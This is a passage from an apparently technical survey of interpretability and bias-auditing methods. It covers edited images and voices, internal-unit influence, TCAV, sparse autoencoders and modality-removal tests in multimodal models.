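A lower score after both kinds of shift might still be related to skin. To check this, Xu made placebo edits to the same 210 photographs. The most informative edit applied the same lightness shifts to everything except the skin. For LAION-Aesthetics, the penalty was 0.81 times the penalty for changing the skin, and for PickScore it was 1.22 times. Both confidence intervals include 1, so the results are consistent with equal penalties, but the intervals are wide (0.54 to 1.19 for LAION-Aesthetics).

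Two other placebos rotated the colours of the whole picture or blurred it. LAION-Aesthetics lowered its scores for these edits too, and its penalty for blur was about six times its penalty for the change in skin lightness. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures, and ImageReward to pictures with rotated colours. Of the four scorers, the claim that they score unaltered pictures higher therefore holds fully only for LAION-Aesthetics and partly for PickScore.

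Xu also looked for differences between seven demographic groups, with 30 faces in each. A test of the overall spread across groups found significant differences for only one scorer, HPSv2. For LAION-Aesthetics, the largest gap between any two groups had a p-value of 0.014, but there are 21 possible pairs, and one of them is likely to look unusual by chance.

None of this rules out racial bias in the scorers, because lightening someone's skin by 15 units doesn't change their hair texture or face shape. Xu cites a separate audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues that compared pictures of people from different groups. In that audit, adjusting generated pictures to raise their ImageReward or HPS scores changed the apparent race of more than 80% of the Black subjects to white. The two audits measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

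### Which attributes can an editor isolate?

Xu tried a similar experiment with body shape by stretching or narrowing the torso in 54 generated pictures. Three of the scorers again gave the unaltered pictures the highest scores. However, scores fell as the distortion increased (correlation −0.40) and had almost no correlation with measured body width (0.004). The result for body width is weak evidence, because the width measure hardly responded to the stretching. But the correlation with distortion is enough to show that the experiment could not separate the effect of body shape from that of damage to the picture.

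From this contrast Xu derives three conditions that an attribute must meet before an edit of the pixels can measure bias:

| Condition | Skin lightness | Body width |
|---|---|---|
| The editor can change it without altering the pose, composition or background | Yes | No, because changing the body's outline moves other pixels |
| The edit is reversible and leaves few traces | Yes, since no skin pixels went outside the possible colour range | No, because stretching distorts the picture |
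| A continuous measure confirms that the attribute changed | Yes, since measured skin tone moved in the right direction in 98% of cases | No, since measured width barely followed the edit |

If an attribute fails any of these conditions, the experiment can show how a scorer reacts to altered pictures but not whether it is biased. For body shape, Xu recommends photographing many people in the same clothes and pose, with the same camera. This avoids distortion, but the people will also differ in other ways.

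### Fair to the edited face, unfair to the group

A person's sex is difficult to edit in a photograph because it affects many parts of the face. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of photographs. Five annotators then voted on each edit. Their guidelines covered nine features, including facial hair, the jawline, the Adam's apple and the hairline, and required the rest of the face to stay the same.

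The researchers kept an edit only if at least three annotators approved it, which left 230 of 720 edits in the CelebA collection and 144 of 632 in LFW. Five new annotators checked these and judged that sex had changed correctly in 97% and 99% of them, and that hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96% and 94%. The filter makes the edits that remain more reliable, but they may come mostly from faces that are easy to edit.

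With these pictures, Jung and colleagues compared two kinds of fairness. A classifier is counterfactually fair if it gives the same answer to a photograph and its edited version. They measured violations by the share of pairs with different answers. For fairness between groups, they used

max | P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y) |,

where A is the person's sex, Y the correct answer and Ŷ the classifier's answer. This is the largest gap between the sexes in how often the classifier gives a particular answer to people for whom the same answer is correct. Earlier studies of tables had found that counterfactual fairness can bring group fairness with it.

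The results below are for a network that recognises blond hair. The middle row shows a network trained to produce similar outputs for each photograph and its edited version.

| Training | Answers that changed with sex | Gap between groups | Answers that changed with hair length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Matching outputs for edited pairs | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
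| The new method, CKD | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

Matching the outputs made the network less sensitive to the sex edits but slightly widened the gap between groups. Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which differs between men and women on average but is not caused by facial features such as a beard or jawline. The edits did not change hair length, so training on them did not stop the network from using it. Jung and colleagues also prove that if a classifier never changes its answer when sex is edited, the gap between groups is at most the classifier's greatest sensitivity to attributes such as hair length. Such a classifier is counterfactually fair but can still treat groups very differently.

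CKD starts from an ordinary network, which depends less on hair length than the network with matched outputs. It then trains a new network whose output for both versions of each photograph should be close to the average of the ordinary network's two outputs. This greatly reduced the gap but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points.

### Changing the voice and keeping the words

Voice conversion is a similar edit for speech: it changes who seems to be speaking but keeps the words. According to *Expose Your Disguise* (2026), current systems usually split a recording into one set of numbers for the speaker's identity and another for the content. They then replace the identity numbers with those of a different speaker and generate a new recording.

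*Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) edits recorded voices to look for the source of a bias. The language models it tests take spoken questions, and their answers to questions involving stereotypes leaned towards men. If the models were reacting to the sound of the voice, this lean should weaken when the voice gives no clue to gender. The researchers made the voices gender-ambiguous by averaging numerical representations of several speakers' voices, and checked the result with software that classifies voices by gender. All the models kept the same lean. The researchers conclude that it may have nothing to do with the speaker's apparent gender, and suspect that it arises when the models turn speech into internal representations.

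This negative result is useful because comparing the answers given to men and women could not have identified the cause. But it depends on how well the conversion worked, since a voice that gender classifiers rate as neutral may still contain cues that a language model can use.

Such audits need to keep the words the same, because words also suggest gender. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) tested five models that answer speech with speech. The worst model misidentified the gender of 90% of speakers when their words clashed with gender stereotypes, compared with 2% when their words matched them. If men and women spoke different sentences in an audit, auditors could easily mistake this effect for a reaction to the voice.

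Voice conversion often disturbs rhythm, intonation and speaking rate as well as changing the intended attribute, according to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that changing the speed of a recording by a quarter affected models' answers noticeably more than changing its loudness. If a model answers differently to a man's voice and its converted version, the change of pace could therefore be the cause. An auditor can check this with a placebo, converting the recording to another voice of the same gender.

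Conversion may also change too little. According to the survey, ordinary voice conversion keeps the speaker's accent, so it cannot be used to test for accent bias. Software made to change accents can also damage the recording. In *FAC-FACodec* (2025), converting at maximum strength raised the American accent score from 71 to 90, compared with rebuilding the recording without conversion, but similarity to the original speaker fell from 0.98 to 0.88 and the word error rate rose from 5% to 15%. A speech recogniser might therefore make more mistakes on the converted recording because of the damage rather than the accent.

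Some audits compare separate voices instead of converting one voice into another. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) clones one male and one female voice for each accent and generates the same 40 questions in every voice. Because each accent has only one voice per gender, an apparent gender difference could be a difference between two individuals. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) pairs recordings of male and female speakers who say the same words, with similar accents, ages and recording lengths. Its 1,370 samples include both real and synthetic recordings. Using many pairs reduces the influence of any one speaker, but the two speakers in a pair still differ in unmeasured ways.

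### Is "change only gender" a coherent instruction?

The case for changing only a named attribute begins with experiments on written applications. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) cites a well-known study in which university staff assessed identical applications for a laboratory manager job, some under the name John and others under Jennifer. The staff were significantly more likely to favour John. Only the name differed, so it must have caused the preference.

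To find out whether an image classifier uses gender to recognise doctors, Goyal et al. would ideally replace each male doctor in a picture with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. They accept that this is difficult but think an approximation is worthwhile.

The argument against editing a named attribute is that a face or voice has no single field for gender. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech recognisers, changes a network's activations for recordings of men to resemble those for recordings of women. It calls the direction from male to female "analytical shorthand" and says that the comparison groups are not causal counterfactuals. It warns that treating one group's speech as the target can imply that others ought to sound like that group. On this view, a man's recording has no single correct female version, because women differ in pitch, intonation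 and pace, and an editor has to choose among them.

The measured effect of an attribute can depend on which features are counted as part of it. Jung and colleagues say "sex" rather than "gender" because they edit visible physical characteristics, not a social identity. But they had to let the annotators accept changes in make-up, which is not a sex characteristic, because the editor tended to remove it when making women look more masculine. A classifier that reacted only to make-up could then appear to react to sex. They did not count hair length as part of sex, although changing it altered more of the ordinary network's outputs than changing sex did (15% against 10%, on different sets of photographs). Someone who counted long hair as part of a feminine appearance would have reported a larger effect for the same network.

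The objection shows that the instruction is incomplete, as "set total cholesterol to medium" was, but this doesn't make such experiments meaningless. An editor can follow a more specific instruction, such as "change the jawline, facial hair and hairline, and keep the hair length and make-up", and a reader can check the edit. The result then describes the influence of the changed features. To make a broader claim about gender, an auditor can use several lists of features, or several target voices, and report how much the results vary.

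Even a perfect edit of one attribute can have different effects depending on the speaker's other attributes. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) rated how helpful speech models' answers were to speakers with different accents. Among speakers with Eastern European accents, answers to men scored 0.38 points higher than answers to women. Among those with American and southern British accents, women received the more helpful answers. Averaging over accents would partly cancel these differences, so an audit of gender in speech should report results for each accent.

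## Measuring influence inside the network

An analyst who can look inside a network can measure how much its internal units influence its output and then find out what the influential ones represent, instead of working with pixels, samples or edited voices. The idea came from the group behind the formula for named inputs. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) applies it to VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A unit deep in the network may respond to a wheel wherever it appears in a photograph, so its average influence over many photographs can be meaningful, unlike a pixel's.

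### The influence of an internal unit

The analyst first cuts the network in two at some layer, which Leino and colleagues call taking a slice. The part before the cut, h, turns an image x into a list of activations z = h(x). The part after the cut, g, turns those activations into the quantity of interest. The influence of unit j is then

χ(j) = average of ∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x), over images x drawn from P.

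The partial derivative ∂g/∂zⱼ is the rate at which the quantity of interest changes when the activation of unit j rises slightly and the other activations stay the same. P is the distribution of interest, which can cover a single photograph, all photographs of one class or a whole dataset.

The choice of quantity matters as much here as it does for named inputs. Suppose one unit responds to wheels with activation w and another responds to hard roofs with activation r. The score for "sports car" is 3w + 2r, and the score for "convertible" is 3w − r. The wheel unit has an influence of 3 on the sports-car score, and the roof unit has an influence of 2. The difference between the two scores is 3r, so the wheel unit has no influence on it and the roof unit has an influence of 3.

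Leino and colleagues measured influence inside VGG16 on a photograph of a sports car. The two units in a middle layer with the most influence on the "sports car" output responded to the wheel and the side of the car. For the "sports car" output minus the "convertible" output, the most influential unit responded to the hard top. They interpreted each unit by calculating which pixels influenced its activation. The resulting pictures illustrate the method but do not test it.

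They justify the formula with five conditions and prove that no other measure meets them all:

- In a model that is just a weighted sum, the influence of an input is its weight.
- If two models respond identically to small changes in an input on every case in the distribution, that input has the same influence in both.
- The influence over a mixture of groups is the weighted average of the influences within the groups.
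- Cutting the network at a different place makes no difference if the unit and its effect on the output stay the same.
- An internal unit that always computes exactly the value of some input has the influence that the input would have had.

Because of the second condition, the measure depends only on how the network behaves around real images, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a fill. But a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the output rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays level. If the activation is 3, the derivative is 0, yet switching the unit off would lower the output. For this reason, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat derivatives as a local approximation in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods for studying networks. To test the unit's influence directly, the analyst can apply the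 formula for input influence to the unit, setting its activation to another value and running the rest of the network.

### Classifiers made from a few units

To test their ranking, Leino and colleagues kept the units in a layer with the strongest positive and negative influence on a class, set the rest of the layer's 4,096 units to zero and measured recall, the share of the class's pictures that the network still labelled correctly. They did this for five ImageNet classes, then repeated the test keeping the units that were most active on pictures of each class.

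| Class | Whole network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best classifiers built from units chosen by influence used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% were enough to match the whole network. When units were chosen by activation, at least half were needed to match it, and classifiers with about 1% recognised no chainsaws. A unit can apparently be very active in pictures of chainsaws without contributing to the answer "chainsaw". Discarding units also removes support for rival classes, so the gain in recall doesn't show that the original network relied only on the selected units. But none of the classifiers gave false positives, so they were not labelling every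 image a chainsaw.

A second experiment supports the claim that the same internal units are influential across different images. The researchers switched off units in order of influence. A single ranking for the whole class lowered the network's output almost as fast as a separate ranking for each image. When they ranked pixels instead of units, the class ranking did much worse.

### Why one unit can mean several things

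Some units are harder to interpret than the roof unit because they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a unit that reacts to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of activations.

For example, two units could represent three concepts if fur sets them to (1, 0), a wheel to (0, 1) and grass to (1, 1). The first unit is then active for both fur and grass, so switching it off disturbs both. A picture with fur and a wheel would produce the same activations as grass, so the scheme works only if few concepts occur together. Larger layers make it easier to keep the combinations distinct. If networks work this way, it makes more sense to intervene on a direction, meaning a fixed combination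 of activations, than on a single unit.

### Directions for concepts that a person chooses

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, the score that overstated the effect of colour in the experiment with red and green bars. To find a direction for "striped", the analyst collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, along with random pictures. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction v is perpendicular to the boundary between them. The sensitivity of a class to the concept in one picture is

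S = Σ vⱼ ∂g/∂zⱼ,

a weighted sum of the derivatives that Leino and colleagues average. The TCAV score depends only on how often S is positive across the class's pictures.

Any set of pictures produces a direction, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. For zebras, this check rejected "dotted", which had a misleadingly high score, and kept "striped".

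They also tested TCAV where the answer was known. They wrote captions on pictures of cabs, zebras and cucumbers, sometimes with the wrong word, and trained four networks on them. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it had relied on the caption or the picture, and TCAV's results closely matched this. Fifty people who saw ordinary attribution maps correctly picked whether the caption or the picture was more important only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

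Repeating the procedure doesn't separate concepts that usually occur together, like "cat" and "white" in the earlier example. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, object that TCAV reveals only correlations. The link between the direction and the word "striped" is only a correlation, but the derivative measures how the output responds to a small step along the direction, whatever the direction stands for.

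### Directions that a program finds

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without a list of concepts. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations x as a longer list f(x), in which nearly all entries are zero, and to rebuild x from it. The version that Stevens and colleagues use computes

f(x) = max(0, W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

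Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the entries in f(x). Each entry is called a feature, and its direction is the matching column of W_dec, written wₖ. Stevens and colleagues trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on activations from image patches.

To test a feature, they change its value and leave the other features alone. The rebuilt activations are never exact, so they add back whatever the autoencoder lost. The result is

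x′ = x + (new value − old value) × wₖ.

They then run the rest of the network on x′ and compare the outputs. Editing features for a bird's markings changed the predicted species. In a network that labels every part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" while preserving the other elements.

Naming a feature is harder than changing it. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in the network CLIP that responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and a famous pavement pattern, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A feature in another network, DINOv2, also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps.

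### Raising a feature to see what it does

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, but these images often have several things in common. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) instead give a model a blank white image, add one feature's direction at every position and prompt the attached language model to describe the image. They examined 300 features for which the steering label and the usual label differed most in how well they matched the active area. When the usual method highlighted the active areas with a heatmap, its label named an animal while the steering label described the background for about 42% to 48% of these features. When it covered everything except the active areas, this fell to 6% to 8%. The rates for all features are probably lower, because the researchers chose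 the features with the largest disagreement.

Labels from blank images also have weaknesses. In one test, an image generator drew pictures from each label. For Gemma 3, pictures drawn from blank-image labels activated the labeled feature more than random photographs did in 68% of cases, compared with 79% for the usual labels and 84% for labels that used both kinds of evidence.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, raise or lower a feature in the image patches where it is most active, then use a decoder trained to reconstruct images from activations to show the effect as a picture. The images that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, but also birds in flight and birds with prominent tails, so it was unclear what the feature represented. Raising the feature turned the tail white, which suggested that the feature represents colour.

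In a test of whether such pictures help, a language model received two new photographs and different kinds of evidence about a feature. It had to choose the photograph that activated the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for features of the network DINOv3.

| Evidence | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
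| Pictures with high activation | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| High activation, plus reconstructions | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| High and low activation | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| High and low activation, plus reconstructions | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Adding pictures with low activation to those with high activation helped in all eight combinations of dataset and network, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and requires no decoder. Also adding reconstructions helped further in seven of the eight, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Looking at pictures that barely activate a feature is therefore a better first step than building anything more elaborate.

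Control over the features was also imperfect. For features of single patches, the monitored feature moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. For features of the token that summarises the whole image, the figure was 87.0%. The researchers changed these features indirectly, by combining the patch features that influenced the token.

There is no agreed score for how understandable a feature is. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used language models to label features from captions of image patches and then predict each patch's activation from the label. They checked this measure in a user study. The standard quality scores for sparse autoencoders didn't correlate with the measure or with one another.

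### Features in speech encoders

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of two speech encoders, the networks that turn a recording into activations. The two were the encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper and HuBERT, which learned from unlabelled speech. The researchers found features for laughter, whispering, sighs and sneezes, and for the beginning and end of speech.

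They also labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present more than half the time the feature was active. In the final layers, at least one active feature had the correct label 92% of the time for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This is a lenient test, because about 50 features are active at any moment and only one needs the correct label.

Speech sounds are spread over many features. To make spoken "A" nearly unrecognisable among letter names, the researchers had to remove 1,152 of the 6,144 features, or about 19%. The network could still recognise the other vowels until they had removed more than 27% of all features, so the vowels relied on partly separate features. An influence score for a single feature would explain little about how the network recognises "A".

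Changing features can also correct a fault. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Moderate changes to 100 features reduced these false detections from 37% to 11% and raised the word error rate on real speech only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Changes three times as strong nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) applies similar tools to the same fault. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for features that control a speaker's apparent age, gender and accent.

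Automatic labels are less reliable for speech than for other sounds. Aparin and colleagues used captioning software trained mainly on music and everyday noises. It produced useful labels such as "ringing alarms", but it described a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that its labels and their scores came from the same language model, so a consistent mistake would raise the scores.

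### Evidence that leaves its place

Activations in most image networks are laid out in a grid, and it is tempting to treat a position in a late layer as the same place in the photograph. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, show why this is risky. They ran a classifier on pairs of images that differed in one cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer in turn, they took the activations at the cue's positions from the run without the cue and copied them into the run with it. They then let the network finish and calculated the cue's withdrawability at layer l:

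W(l) = [score with cue − score after copying at l] / [score with cue − score without cue].

Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If copying at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, W is 2.7/3 = 0.9, so overwriting the cue's location removes most of the cue's effect. If copying at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, W is 0.3/3 = 0.1.

Wang and Lu define lock-in as W falling below a threshold and staying there for several layers. They tested ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on two collections of composite pictures, one of birds and one of cars. Lock-in occurred for 86% to 93% of the cues, depending on the network and collection, and the median starting point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In 80% to 89% of cases, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread to other positions before W collapsed.

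Some loss of withdrawability is inevitable. If a transformer bases its answer on a summary token, overwriting the patches after the last layer can't change anything. The informative finding is how early the loss occurs. Wang and Lu claim only that changing the cue's original positions no longer removes its effect, not that the effect has become irreversible. People had also built the cues into the pictures, mostly as whole backgrounds, and a small object might behave differently.

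This result means that a bright cell in an attribution map drawn from a late layer doesn't establish that the evidence came from that part of the photograph. Conversely, overwriting the background's cells in a late layer could have almost no effect even if the network depended on the background. Maps from methods such as Grad-CAM, which use late activations, can be misread in this way. An analyst can avoid this mistake by changing the region in the image itself or by tracing a unit back to the pixels that influence it, as Leino and colleagues did with the car's roof.

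The timing also matters for repairs. Wang and Lu trained a program to choose a layer for each image before lock-in and replace the cue's activations there. The program must be given the cue's location. On the bird pictures, accuracy for the worst-performing group was 93.8%, compared with 91.4% when the program always used the best single layer and 75.8% for the ordinary network.

### Is it worth opening the network?

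The main reason to measure internal units is to make statements that hold across images. A map of one photograph can show that a roof mattered there, but a roof unit found to be influential across hundreds of photographs can support the claim that a network generally distinguishes sports cars from convertibles by their roofs. TCAV produced a similar finding for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. When grading mild cases, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. This is consistent with its often grading mild cases one level too high.

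All these methods require access to the network's activations, and most also require derivatives, so an outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot use them. Such an auditor has to cover regions of the input or edit it instead.

The features may also depend on the autoencoder that found them. Aparin and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starts and counted how many features reappeared. For HuBERT, about 7% of features reappeared in the first layer, 70% in the tenth and 51% in the last. Anyone reporting a feature should therefore say whether a second autoencoder also found it. Features also differed between models, and only about 3% of those in HuBERT's last layer had a counterpart in Whisper's.

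Setting a unit to zero or raising a feature to several times its usual value can create a combination of activations that no real image or recording would produce. Whisper's 98.4% error rate probably resulted from such a combination. Copying activations from a run on another real input, as Wang and Lu do, is safer, but the mixture may still be unnatural, like a digit spliced together from two others. The rest of the network can also compensate for the change. Mueller and colleagues cite studies of transformers in which other components took over after researchers switched one off, which makes the missing component look unimportant.

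Even a well-chosen intervention may not have the same effect on every input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites experiments on language models in which the effect of the same intervention varied between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended. An analyst should keep altered activations within the range that real inputs produce, try several strengths and report how the effect varies across images. If a feature is thought to represent a car's roof, replacing the roof in the photograph should change the output in the same direction as altering the feature does.

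## Measuring how far a multimodal model uses its images and sound

A multimodal model takes text together with images, sound or video. Many are language models with an added encoder, which turns the picture or recording into tokens that the language model processes alongside the text. When the text is a question, the model can often answer correctly without using the other input. For example, "yellow" is usually the right answer when someone asks the colour of a banana in a photograph. An analyst should therefore check whether the picture affected the answer at all before measuring which regions influenced it.

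Here the analyst intervenes on a whole modality, meaning one kind of input, such as the image or the audio. The analyst removes it, swaps it for a different image or recording, or replaces it with a written version, then asks the same question and compares the answers.

### Taking the picture away

The results depend heavily on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models answered 40% to 69% of a set of basic questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. In contrast, *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six widely used image and video benchmarks and found that, in every case, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy gained by adding them. For example, a model could score 45% without images and 75% with them.

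If a model scores high on a benchmark without seeing the images, the benchmark is a poor test of vision. The model may still use the images when it has them, even to reach answers it could have guessed. Swapping the image is a better test of whether the model uses it. If a model is asked what color a banana is, and its answer changes to "green" when the photograph is replaced with one of a green banana, the new image caused the change.

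The effect of removing an image also depends on when it is removed. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, cut a model's access to the image while it was writing its answer, but kept the activations it had already computed. Accuracy fell if they cut access before the model had expressed the relevant attribute. Even when the text written so far was identical, the effect depended on whether the image had been available while the model processed the question. Information from the image can evidently move to other positions, as Wang and Lu found in image classifiers, so a late cut may understate the image's influence.

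### Replacing a recording with its transcript

A transcript keeps the words of a recording but not the voice. Tan and Zhang (2026), in *GlobeAudio*, used this difference to test Qwen3-Omni-Flash on 5,637 multiple-choice questions. Native speakers wrote the questions about short YouTube clips of natural speech in English, Russian, Chinese, Thai, Bengali and Singlish.

| Input besides the question | Average accuracy |
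|---|---|
| Recording | 72.11% |
| Transcript | 63.42% |
| Nothing | 47.20% |

Replacing the recording with a transcript lowered the score by 8.69 points, and removing both lowered it by 24.91, so the words alone provided about two thirds of the recording's benefit. The model still scored far above the 25% expected from random guessing when it had neither the recording nor the transcript, so the questions and answer options must reveal a lot about the correct answers.

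Tan and Zhang attribute the 8.69-point loss mainly to prosody (the melody, rhythm and stress of speech) and other vocal cues. They consider it a lower bound because many of the questions concern cultural knowledge that a transcript can also convey. However, the loss reflects everything the transcript fails to preserve, including background sounds, changes of speaker and anything transcribed incorrectly.

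### Dividing the credit between two modalities

When a model receives both video and sound, removing each in turn can miss evidence that they share, just as covering one region of a picture can. With only two units, the Shapley value is easy to calculate exactly. If f is the model's score for a word, then

φ(video) = ½ [f(both) − f(audio only)] + ½ [f(video only) − f(neither)]

φ(audio) = ½ [f(both) − f(video only)] + ½ [f(audio only) − f(neither)].

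Suppose a clip shows a barking dog, and the word "dog" scores 10 with both modalities, 9 with video only, 6 with audio only and 2 with neither. Removing the video lowers the score by 4, and removing the audio lowers it by 1. These drops add up to 5, but removing both lowers the score by 8. The Shapley values are ½(4) + ½(7) = 5.5 for video and ½(1) + ½(4) = 2.5 for audio, which add up to 8.

The missing 3 points come from evidence present in both modalities. The joint effect, f(both) − f(video only) − f(audio only) + f(neither), is 10 − 9 − 6 + 2 = −3. A negative value means the modalities overlap, and a positive one means they add more together than separately. The Shapley value splits the overlap equally, adding 1.5 to each drop, so it always ranks two modalities in the same order as their drops.

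*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) keeps the joint effect as a separate number. In the example, its method would give 7 for video alone, 4 for audio alone and −3 for the joint effect. The paper applies this to classifiers that take images with text, and removes a modality by substituting counterfactual versions of it instead of blanks.

A percentage for each modality can hide contributions that cancel out. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) calculates the Shapley value of every token, drops the minus signs and divides the audio total by the total for audio and text. Suppose two audio tokens have values of +3 and −3 and one text token has a value of +2. The audio share is then 6/8, or 75%, although the two audio contributions sum to zero. The share can also depend on how finely the analyst divides each modality. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) groups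 image patches into larger units to keep image and text balanced.

### Tracing each word to its sources

A removal test changes the conditions under which the model uses everything else. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, instead traced the score of each word while the model had both video and sound. They asked nine open models to describe 300 videos in one sentence each. To produce a word, a transformer repeatedly takes weighted sums of values from earlier positions in its input and output. The researchers held the weights at their actual values, worked backwards from the word's score and credited each position with the amount it supplied. This gives

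score = video + audio + prompt + text already written + remainder.

In six models, constants in the network and tokens that precede the video supplied 38% to 88% of the score for the words studied. The method credits the position that supplied a value even when the information originated elsewhere, so credit for "text already written" may belong to a sound that influenced an earlier word.

Video contributed more than audio overall in all nine models. Audio mattered relatively more for words that describe a sound, such as "crying", than for words that name its source, such as "baby". In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, audio contributed more than video to 22% of the sound words and 8% of the source words.

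To check the tracing, Cascone and colleagues blacked out the video or silenced the audio and recalculated the score of the same word. In seven models, removing the modality with the larger traced contribution lowered the score more for 77% to 91% of words. The share was 68% for Ola-7B and 57% for MiniCPM-o 4.5.

Removing the video usually causes the larger drop, which makes these percentages less impressive. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, always guessing "video" would have been right for 85% of words, compared with 91% for the tracing. The tracing was right for 97% of the words for which video mattered more, but only 54% of those for which audio did. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, always guessing "video" would have been right slightly more often than the tracing.

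Removal tests can miss an input's contribution when another input's contribution rises to replace it. When silence replaced the sound in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, tracing showed that the audio's contribution to source words fell by 0.66 on average, but the video's rose by 0.69. The total hardly changed, so a removal test alone would have suggested that the sound contributed nothing. The two-player Shapley value also measures the sound's effect when the screen is black. It matched the tracing on whether audio raised or lowered the score for 95% of words, compared with 48% for removing the audio alone.

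The researchers also swapped the soundtracks of 25 pairs of clips, such as a croaking frog and a chainsaw. When Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned the event that was only audible, audio contributed 5.90 to the word for it on average and video contributed 0. Some models rarely mentioned such events. Both versions of video-SALMONN 2 Pro described only the visible event in 39 of the 50 mismatched clips, and neither described only the audible event in any of them.

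### When silence raises the score

Silence is no more neutral for these models than it was for the sound classifiers described earlier. In both MiniCPM-o models, silencing the audio raised the average score of the words under study. Cascone and colleagues repeated the test with quiet white noise. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the average changes were as follows:

| Replacement for the sound | Words for the source | Words for the sound |
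|---|---|---|
| Silence | +1.20 | +2.98 |
| White noise | −2.15 | +3.54 |

The rise of 1.20 is within the margin of error, but the other three changes are clear. An analyst who used only white noise would conclude that the recording supported words such as "baby", but one who used only silence would not. The Shapley value doesn't solve this problem by averaging over orders, because it uses the same replacements. Obscuring both modalities raised this model's median score from 106.75 to 129.38, which would make the combined influence of video and sound negative.

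### Representing a tone of voice without using it

If replacing a voice barely changes the answer, the model may not have detected the difference, or may have detected it without using it. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, separated these possibilities for prosody in four audio-language models. They used recordings with the same or nearly the same words, spoken either as a question or a statement, or in a happy, sad, angry or neutral tone.

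They followed the cue through each model:

1. They trained simple classifiers on the encoder's activations to see whether the cue was present in what the language model received.
2. They applied the language model's final step to the activations of earlier layers. If "question" scored higher relative to "statement" for real questions than for real statements, the model represented the difference in a form close to its own output.
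3. They measured how often the model gave the correct answer from a transcript alone, from the recording, and from a transcript with a written note about the delivery. The share of the possible improvement that the recording achieved is (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript).
4. They changed the activations in the layer where the cue was clearest and checked whether the answer moved in the expected direction.

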